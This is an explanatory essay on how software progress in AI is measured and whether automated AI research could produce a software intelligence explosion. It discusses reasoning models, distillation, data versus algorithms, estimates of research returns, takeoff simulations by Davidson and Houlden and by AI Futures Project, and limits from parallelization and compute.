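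A company buys a copy of a website once, but it has to keep paying for new tasks because each one stops being useful once the model has mastered it. One person Barber and Denain interviewed suggested discarding tasks once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Several interviewees said the hardest part of expanding was managing the experts and checking their work. An AI that wrote its own tasks could remove much of this labour, but the company would still have to pay for the compute to train on them.

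### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for a family of models without reasoning training. They also compared each reasoning model with the older model its developers had probably built it from.

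On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 was about 9× ahead of GPT-4o. Ho and Berg estimate a gain of around 10× on this benchmark and two collections of competition mathematics. Estimates for Anthropic's step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of 10×. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, so the gain on these benchmarks is large relative to the extra training compute.

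The estimate leaves out the cost of using the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking switched off, and switching it on multiplied the number by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to the longer thinking. If the two halves are equal factors that multiply to 10×, each is about 3.2×, and customers pay for the longer thinking every time they use the model.

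The cost of longer answers can quickly exceed the saving on pre-training. Suppose reasoning lets a developer spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million. By Chinchilla's rule, a tenth of the compute means about a third as many parameters, so each token costs about a third as much to produce. If the model writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens, an answer still costs 3 to 6 times as much. If the larger model's answers cost one cent each, the extra cost uses up the $180 million saving after roughly 3 to 9 billion answers. Epoch AI put ChatGPT's audience at close to a billion people a week in early 2026, so a company with that many users could produce that many answers within weeks.

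The burden may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly. If costs fall 5× to 10× a year, the rate in *The Price of Progress*, a 10- to 20-fold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in one to two years. *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also argues that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of extra thinking, and this part of the gain does push the frontier.

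A 10× gain on mathematics doesn't apply everywhere. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked, and very little at writing fiction or guessing where someone took a photograph. They are also unsure which older model OpenAI used as the base for some of its reasoning models. The estimated gain from reasoning could also be too low, because the curve for ordinary models includes some software progress, which makes compute look more useful than it is.

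### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It beat GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, on many useful tasks, but probably took less training compute. OpenAI had increased training compute with each earlier generation.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to new reasoning techniques. Most developers had been spending about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Once they could use post-training compute effectively, tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. As an illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

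OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, practice data and time, and competitors such as Anthropic were ahead at coding. According to Epoch, OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

Final training runs alone understate how much compute AI development uses. Epoch also found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. But OpenAI used more chips overall, even while using fewer for one training run. Its spending on research compute, which includes experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

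Scaling up pre-training still worked for GPT-4.5. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, all released within eight months, to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 had about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, and its scores were at or above the level this trend predicted. However, post-training had become a much cheaper way to improve a model.

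That advantage could not last long. Epoch cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. A $2 million budget growing at that rate reaches $200 million in eight months. If pre-training costs only $20 million, tripling the post-training budget from there would nearly triple the cost of the whole model. In September 2025 Epoch therefore expected training compute to start growing again, with GPT-6 probably using more than GPT-4.5.

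### Better data or better algorithms

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that analysts should separate data from algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025 that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's developers used huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 might still be better at recalling obscure forum posts, but no benchmark tests this.

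Millidge also pointed to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written and human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from large AI developers. Millidge thought this spending might be growing as fast as spending on compute, but had too little data to be sure and called the evidence "theoretically just vibes". Millidge proposed separating the effects of data and model design by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute.

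In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han took seven published model recipes and seven public data sets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using combinations of them, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved compute efficiency 12.0× and better recipes improved it 3.7×. Measured in orders of magnitude, data accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

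The product of the two gains is 44×, but the 2025 recipe and data together were only about 15× as efficient as the 2019 recipe and data, a gain of 1.57× a year. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall when they combined changes to the Transformer.

These experiments support Millidge, but only at a small scale. Patel and Han think filtering helps small models most, because large ones have room for lower-quality text as well. They also argue that the main benefit of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which a test at 10^19 FLOP can't measure. They left out synthetic data, expert-written data and reinforcement learning, the kinds of data that cost the most.

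The formula for effective compute counts data as "software", so a gain from filtering free web pages does count as software progress. For a forecaster, though, it is a different kind of gain, because filtering has a limit. Most of the data sets in the experiment are selections from the same public archive of the web. Once developers can't improve the selection any further, they have to buy data or generate it with another model.

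### Byrnes's breakdown of the total

Byrnes is also sceptical that algorithms explain most software progress, and divides it into five parts:

| Part | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Optimizers, mixture-of-experts | Probably under 10× since 2018, besides the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule |
| Longer inputs | Designs that need less memory for long texts | Important, but no figure |
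| Tuning for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 3× to 20× over an early version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written data, distillation | Important; no overall figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Reasoning, images, tools | Not really a matter of efficiency |

Tuning hardware can lead analysts to count the same chips twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, and congestion in the connections between them cuts the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%, and the company might report a 1.5× software gain. An analyst who multiplies this by the doubling of the chips gets 3×, when the company's usable compute has only doubled.

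Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting explains Dario Amodei's guess of 4× a year, which would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. Some commenters replied that Amodei may have meant only the current rate. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, is still puzzled by the figure.

As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, an open project that matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold reduction could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning and 8× from better data. Byrnes guessed this split to fit the total, but it is fairly close to what Patel and Han later measured: 3.7× for recipes and 12× for data.

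### Fast progress without a teacher

Distillation and synthetic data cannot explain all of the measured software progress. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Ho agrees that better data accounts for much of the gain but, mainly because of these studies, is not convinced that it accounts for all of it.

*ELECTRA* introduced a training method in which a small network replaces some of the words in a text and the main network learns to spot the replacements. The main network therefore learns from every word, whereas BERT learns from only the 15% of words hidden during training. Mercier rebuilt the smallest version on a single graphics card, without first needing a larger model. The rebuilt model used about 0.04 petaflop/s-days, a quarter of DistilBERT's compute, and scored 76.7 on GLUE, almost the same as DistilBERT's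 77.0.

A reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, offers a weaker example. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. None of the developers used distillation or data aimed at the test. But the older model is the more efficient one, so this is evidence of large differences between developers rather than progress over time. The reply finds no algorithm in the Gopher paper that would obviously explain the gap, and better data may well be the reason.

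### Finding the budget behind a gain

An auditor should trace each software gain in a scenario to the compute, labour or inference budget it drew on, and count the resources used under that budget. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to match a model that took 10^26, and reports a 10× gain. If the new model is one of five distilled from the old one, its equal share of the old model's training compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding that share brings the total to 3 × 10^25 FLOP and reduces the gain to 3.3×, before counting the compute used to run the old model during distillation. If the new model also writes five times as many tokens per answer, the scenario needs more chips to serve the same customers.

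Whether to count the cost of the teacher model depends on the claim. A small group copying an existing model can ignore that cost, because someone else has already paid it. The first company to reach a new capability has no such teacher. Distillation lowers the cost of matching a capability but does not by itself extend the frontier. Busbridge and colleagues did find students that outperformed their teachers, but ordinary training with enough compute did at least as well.

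In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's automated researchers shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming superintelligent. If OpenBrain does this by distillation, it has to train a larger superintelligent model first, and the auditor can ask when it did so and on which chips.

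## Whether automated research can make software progress accelerate, and how far

Few scenario writers extend one of the historical rates, as they could if they expected automated researchers to work at the same pace as people. In *AI 2027* the progress multiplier climbs from 5 to 2,000 in nine months, because each improvement gives OpenBrain better researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. Whether such a loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Forecasters usually study this with a model that economists developed to explain economic growth.

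### The research production model

The model relates the speed of software progress to the state of the software and the effort going into research:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, as before, and E is research effort, which could be the number of people or AI copies. θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The exponent λ describes how much it helps to add researchers working at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. With λ at 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of the researchers duplicate each other's work.

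Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

When A doubles, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β unless effort rises to make up for it, and the effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). The ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, or r. If r is 2, each doubling of research effort pays for two doublings of software. If r is 0.5, it pays for half a doubling. (Strictly, r refers to cumulative effort, but when effort grows at a steady rate, the running total grows at the same rate.)

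So far E has mostly been people, and it has grown because companies hired more of them. Once AI does the research, E grows with A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If E is proportional to A, then:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a month:

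| | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.93 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Time to a 1,000-fold gain | 7.5 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| Time to a million-fold gain | 11 months | 20 months | 42 months |
| Time to a billion-fold gain | 13 months | 30 months | 98 months |

If λ is 0.6, the doubling times shrink so quickly that A becomes infinite after 15 months, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

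Over the first three orders of magnitude, the two outer cases in the table differ by less than a factor of two, and the length of the first doubling matters more than r does. The value of r becomes decisive only over much larger gains. The table therefore doesn't support the many discussions that treat r = 1 as a sharp line between an explosion and very little progress.

### Estimating r from past research

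Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this model to AI in the March 2025 Forethought paper where they argued that software alone could accelerate progress. They call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion and the decelerating case a fizzle. They set λ to 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson compare that to the present yearly improvement in the best AI systems, including the part that comes from hardware, so even a fizzle could feel fast.

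Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything. If software and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, most of which came from Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
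| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It is the median improvement across many families of algorithms, 28% a year, divided by growth of around 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson put little weight on it.

They then adjusted for what these studies leave out. Post-training and faster thinking might raise r by up to a factor of two, and so might improvements in what models can do, as opposed to how efficiently they do it. This gave a range of about 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, where researchers can't count on ever more chips for experiments. Unlike the noisy measurements in the table above, these adjustments are judgements, and they are as large as the differences the measurements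 were supposed to settle.

### Assuming 3× or 10× a year

None of those fields is language modelling, the field that matters most for current AI. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models in two ways. Using the number of published papers to measure research effort, they got a central estimate above 1, higher than for image recognition or game playing. They were not very happy with this measure because language models borrow heavily from other fields (the residual connections in a Transformer owe a lot to work on images), and a count of language papers misses that effort.

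Their other method used OpenAI's own resources from 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7× a year and staff about 2.3×. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, so effort as a whole grew about 3.2× a year. Then:

r = ln(yearly software gain) ÷ ln(3.2)

They assumed 3× a year for software, the central estimate of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which puts r just under 1. Other rates from the literature give very different answers:

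| Assumed software progress per year | r |
|---|---|
| 1.6× (the NanoGPT speedrun) | 0.4 |
| 2× | 0.6 |
| 3× | 0.96 |
| 10× | 2.0 |
| 50× | 3.4 |

The forecast switches from fizzle to explosion if past software progress was about 3.2× a year or more, and that threshold is almost exactly the most widely cited estimate. An auditor who doesn't know whether past progress was 3× or 10× a year can't tell whether AI research is above or below it.

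Earlier estimates of r relied on the 3× figure, according to Ho in Epoch AI's article on software progress. Ho's best guess is now 10×, so those estimates should rise several-fold, though Ho is unsure how fast progress was before the recent growth in post-training. By the formula above, r roughly doubles. But Ho also thinks the same estimates are drastically too high. If developers got much of the measured gain by scaling up two old inventions, the model counts gains from larger training runs as gains from research. On balance, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than before, and gives about a 15% chance to five OOMs of software progress in a year, the amount that Aschenbrenner expected.

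Using 10× here also creates a mismatch, because Ho's figure is meant to include better data and post-training, while the 3.2× counts only OpenAI's staff and compute. Expert-written tasks from outside suppliers and ideas from academia also improve the software, but the 3.2× leaves them out. The true r is higher than the formula gives if this outside effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, as Ho and Whitfill suspect academic research did, and lower if spending on data grew faster. All these values of r also depend on experiment compute continuing to grow along with the number of researchers. In Ho and Whitfill's simplest version with fixed compute, each r falls by two-thirds, which takes even the 2.0 below 1.

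### How fast automated research would start

Davidson and Houlden turned the argument into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and holds compute constant from then on. The result depends mostly on how much software progress speeds up at the start, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

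For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden had several estimates:

- Five AI researchers, asked directly, expected AI progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. That converts to 10 for software, because software accounts for about half of overall progress.
- When the question broke the gain into separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the answers came to 28 for software.
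- The poll behind *AI 2027*, about working with less compute, implies 21.
- A simple version of the production model gives 15. The 30 copies contribute a factor of 2.8 and the 30-fold thinking speed a factor of 5.5.

In the last estimate, thinking speed contributes more than the number of researchers because a researcher who thinks faster does not duplicate anyone's work. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is below all four estimates, because they expected weaker AI to have found the easiest improvements before full automation. This parameter therefore rests on opinion surveys and a formula, adjusted downward for those earlier improvements. Nobody has yet measured the effect of anything like a 900-fold increase in research labour.

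The estimate of r has more steps:

| Step | r after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Measured, with wide error |
| More capable models are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Training runs stop growing | 1.7 | Two measurements of image recognition |
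| Ideas get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 | A guess about the limits of software |

For the fifth step, Davidson and Houlden multiplied r by 9/16, or 0.56, the ratio of two published doubling times for efficiency in image recognition. Epoch's method gave 9 months, and Hernandez and Brown's study, which tracked a fixed level of performance, gave 16. Later work on language models supports a similar factor of 0.54, based on the doubling times that Forethought took from Gundlach and colleagues, 7 months with growing compute and 13 without. But most of the progress without growing compute came from the Transformer. Leaving it out lowers the factor to about 1/3, and after the remaining steps r is about 0.7 instead of 1.2.

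Davidson and Houlden gave r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates. In their simulations, r also falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. With the median values, r drops from 1.2 to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, or a little under two of the 11 orders of magnitude. Progress is then only about 1.3 times as fast as at the start, and it slows from there. Most of the speed in the median case therefore comes from the initial factor of 8 rather than the feedback loop.

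### Three years of progress in one

The headline results are about overall AI progress. "Three years in one" means a year in which software alone delivers as much as compute and software together did in three recent years, so software has to improve by six years' worth. A constant speed-up of 6 would be enough, with no feedback at all. Davidson and Houlden treated every doubling between 2 and 32 as equally likely, so it is easy to work out how often the initial speed-up alone would reach each result:

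| Result | Constant speed-up needed | Chance of starting at or above it | Chance in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 6× | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 20× | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 18× | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 60× | 0% | 12% |

The assumed initial speed-up alone would give nearly the same one-year results. Feedback speeds up some runs and slows others, and some runs hit the limit, but these effects happen to cancel over a full year. The 57% therefore rests mostly on a few surveys about the initial speed-up, so it is little evidence for a self-accelerating loop. The four-month results depend more on feedback, and the 12% also requires a high r and a distant limit.

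At the recent rate, three years of progress increases effective compute 1,000-fold. That much progress took the field from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. Davidson and Houlden think progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm change. They put about a 20% chance on an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

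The chance of extreme acceleration is sensitive to how the simulation begins. In one variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. This variant starts further from the limit and with a higher r, because the easy improvements have not yet been made, and the chance of 10 years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers to take no more than one significant figure seriously.

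### A ceiling built from human learning

Software can't improve forever, because even the best algorithm needs some minimum amount of computation to do a given task. A scenario in which efficiency rises a billion-fold is therefore possible only if software starts at least that far from its limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much room for improvement there is by comparing AI with a person in two stages.

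They suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train. They estimate that a human brain uses about 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning. If the two are equally capable, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient, so software could improve by 4 OOMs just to match it. Both numbers are very uncertain, and the range they use is 2 to 6 OOMs.

Human learning is not the best possible either. They list the ways in which something could beat it:

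| Source of improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10× to 100,000× |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3× to 10× |
| Better teaching material | 3× to 300× |
| Freedom from the physical constraints on brains | 3× to 100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3× to 10× |
| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3× to 30× |
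| Direct communication between copies | 3× to 10× |

Multiplying these together gives 4 to 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10, because 14 seemed extremely high to them and some of the gains probably overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs from the catch-up stage gives a total of 6 to 16.

The largest entry comes from applying Chinchilla's rule to the brain. A person has perhaps 10^14 synapses and, at one data point a second for 30 years, sees about 10^9 data points. Chinchilla's rule calls for around 20 data points per parameter, so the brain gets about two million times too little data. A model that matched the brain but split its compute between parameters and data according to the rule would need about 4.5 OOMs less compute. The estimate assumes that a synapse is equivalent to a parameter and a second of experience to a token, and that a rule fitted to text models holds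 for brains. Davidson and Houlden say that the brain may follow a quite different rule.

Another weakness of the human anchor is that its 10^24 FLOP leave out evolution's work, much as the compute used to distill a model leaves out the training of its teacher. A baby does not start from random values, because evolution has already shaped the brain's structure and instincts. But the human genome can hold only about 10^9 bits, which limits how much evolution could pass on. Nobody knows how many FLOP of training those bits are worth.

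The human comparison gives some reason to think the first automated researchers would not be near the limit. Eth and Davidson similarly note that people were the first species clever enough to do science, and that this is no reason to think they are the cleverest possible. But the upper half of the range, from 11 to 16 OOMs, is far beyond any measured gain. The largest gain Davidson and Houlden could find in Epoch's work was 2 OOMs over about three years, for GPT-2. They describe the ceiling as largely guesswork and the most uncertain part of their analysis.

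The guess also affects r. In the last step of the earlier calculation, r fell by 0.5 because Davidson and Houlden put the limit about 10 OOMs away and expected researchers to use up 3 of them by 2030. If the limit were only 5 OOMs away, the same arithmetic would lower r from 1.7 to 0.7, and progress from automated research would slow down from the start. A nearby limit therefore weakens the case for an explosion, because it both leaves less room for progress and makes that progress slower.

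### A proven limit on one operation

Mathematics might replace the guesswork, since there is now an exact limit for matrix multiplication, one of the most important operations in AI. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method needs about n^3 steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and later researchers brought it down to 2.371339, as Alman and Li (2026) recount. The only known lower bound on the exponent was 2, since a program has to read and write the n^2 entries, and many researchers conjectured that the true exponent was 2.

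In October 2026, OpenAI's AI found a method for multiplying matrices with exponent 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) works out an explicit algorithm for it. OpenAI then proved that no method can do better, which disproved the old conjecture that the exponent is 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page paper, published on 24 November. For 10,000 by 10,000 matrices, the schoolbook method takes about 10^12 steps, an exponent of 9/4 gives 10^9, and an exponent of 2 would have given 10^8. These counts leave out constant factors, which can make a method with a better exponent slower in practice at any size a developer would use.

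The proof sets a minimum amount of computation for multiplying two large matrices exactly, but not for learning, because a developer can do fewer or smaller multiplications. Chinchilla's rule, data filtering and mixture-of-experts models all saved compute in this way, and would have worked equally well if the exponent had been 2 or 3. Developers also round their numbers heavily, and the theorem does not cover approximate answers. A scenario writer therefore can't cite 9/4 as evidence that software must soon stop improving or that large gains are coming.

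Mathematicians had a precise question about matrix multiplication and more than fifty years to work on it, and the common guess about the limit was still wrong. Nobody has stated the question about learning precisely enough to prove a limit, so the estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs could also be wrong.

### Research taste instead of more researchers

In the models so far, better software has the effect of adding researchers. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), which AI Futures Project published to replace the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, instead makes research taste the main driver of an explosion. Research taste means skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

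Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month. A million extra programmers can write the code for them sooner, but the company still can't run more than 100. A researcher with better taste can choose 100 experiments from which the company learns more. Better taste can therefore keep speeding up progress after coding has stopped being the constraint, and better models would presumably have better taste.

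AI Futures Project's model has three stages. AI automates coding, then its research taste matches that of the best human researcher, and then it improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. To see whether the last stage can accelerate, AI Futures Project considers a case where only taste improves, with no extra compute or better coding. Progress then accelerates if the value of each experiment grows faster than the amount of research needed for each new improvement. If an improvement makes experiments twice as valuable but the next one takes three times as much research, the next one takes 1.5 times as long as the last. If experiments become three times as valuable and the next improvement takes twice as much research, it takes two-thirds as long.

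In the new model's median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, so research taste alone does not cause an explosion. In the older forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Doublings still accelerate in 38% of the new model's simulations, and 17% of simulations are at least as aggressive as the older forecast. In the fastest runs, superintelligence follows full automation of AI research within months, while in the slowest the company needs more compute to reach it at all.

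Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gets a 26% chance from the model that superintelligence arrives within a year of automated coding, and 43% within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60% to account for factors the model omits, such as AI that improves chip production, or research that depends less on experiments. Most of the probability of a fast takeoff therefore comes from the model as it stands, but the three-year figure also depends a good deal on hardware progress, which has physical consequences an auditor could look for.

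The change of model also exposed an error in the old forecast of when AI would automate coding. The forecasters had assumed, without noticing, that software progress doesn't get harder. If AI doubled the speed of research, growth stayed twice as fast forever, which in the production model means β = 0. Correcting this and lowering the estimated help from earlier AI made the median date for a superhuman coder about two years later, out of a total shift of roughly five. Other scenarios with a progress multiplier may rest on the same assumption, so auditors should check for it.

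AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameters have empirical support and that the rest are intuitive guesses. To estimate how quickly research taste improves, the group looked at how fast AI had moved from weak to strong human performance on a variety of measures, and assumed that taste would behave similarly. People in the field estimated how much more valuable a top researcher's choice of experiment is than a typical researcher's. Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff speeds less than its dates, and did not expect much new evidence about takeoff within the following year. Kokotajlo thinks that settling how to model takeoff would help most.

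Kokotajlo also doubts the simulations' result that early automation goes with fast takeoff. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% are more aggressive than the old forecast, about twice the share among all runs. He suspects the opposite could be true, because in a later takeoff there would be far more chips for the automated researchers to use.

### Dividing work among a million researchers

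The production model puts no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so a year of work would take around two hours. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't produce infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

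Trammell (2026) builds this objection into the model in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory with twice the workers and machines can make twice as much of the same product, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the problem into different useful pieces and put the results back together. Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelization technology, and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. In the model, the scarcer of the two, researchers or parallelization technology, limits useful research effort.

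AI research cannot be split into parallel tasks indefinitely, for two reasons. Some computations have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten each one. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next.

The outcome depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard model holds. If it improves more slowly but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research, an explosion happens later. If it only just offsets that difficulty, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate. A fairly small shortfall in coordination is enough to prevent the explosion in the earlier example, where λ was 0.6, β was 0.5 and each doubling took 0.93 times as long as the last. That example assumed a tenfold software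 gain would put ten times as many researchers to useful work. If it puts only eight times as many to work, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last. At 6.8 times, progress no longer accelerates, and below that it slows down.

Trammell does not claim that this will happen. AI copies may be far easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge, share code and results instantly, and won't leave to found competitors. The change from human to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-time jump. Each copy may also become more intelligent, which is a separate route to faster progress and the one AI Futures Project emphasises. But copies of today's models tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics may have progressed faster with Einstein and Bohr working on it than it would have with 100 copies of Einstein.

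We can learn almost nothing from past data on r about the point at which extra researchers stop being useful, because there has usually been more useful work than researchers to do it. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period, and seeing when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit moves.

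For *AI 2027*, the limit matters most when research is first automated. A company whose human researchers could work in coordinated teams then has to find separate, useful work for hundreds of thousands of AI copies. Later growth is easier to absorb, since the number of copies only doubles between the first and last quarters of 2027 in Dean's compute forecast.

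## Experiments and training runs as physical limits on software progress

Even perfectly coordinated AI researchers would need chips both to think and to test their ideas by training models. A better training method would make them more capable only after the company trained a new model with it. Experiments and retraining therefore give an auditor something physical to check, even in a scenario where all the growth comes from software.

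Experiments already take most of the compute that companies devote to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Automated researchers compete with those experiments for chips. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

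Some models of automated research leave out the physical limits that experiments and training runs place on software progress. Tadepalli, for example, asks only when AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves a full account of compute to later work.

### How far labour can replace compute

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function:

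Y = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is the compute available for research and L is the labour, human or AI. If K and L both equal 1 today, so does Y. The weight α describes how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other.

Many economists instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how strongly a company changes its mix of inputs when their relative price changes. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 (ρ is positive) and complements if σ is below 1 (ρ is negative). At σ = 1 (ρ = 0), the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1−α).

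Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a cap of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, the cap is 2^2 = 4 when ρ is −0.5, and 2^5 = 32 when ρ is −0.2. If ρ is zero or positive, Y has no cap.

| Increase in labour, with fixed compute | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.3× | 2.8× | 3.2× | 3.6× |
| 100× | 3.3× | 6.0× | 10× | 17× |
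| 1,000× | 3.8× | 10× | 32× | 96× |
| 100,000× | 4.0× | 20× | 316× | 5,000× |
| Unlimited | 4× | 32× | no cap | no cap |

The cap also depends on the weights. If compute's weight is two-thirds instead of a half, the cap at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32× to under 8×.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies caps of roughly 2× to 100×. One of these estimates, for American manufacturing, has a σ of 0.7, which Forethought calculates would imply a cap of about 6×. Epoch AI had used this estimate to argue that a software-only acceleration could fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

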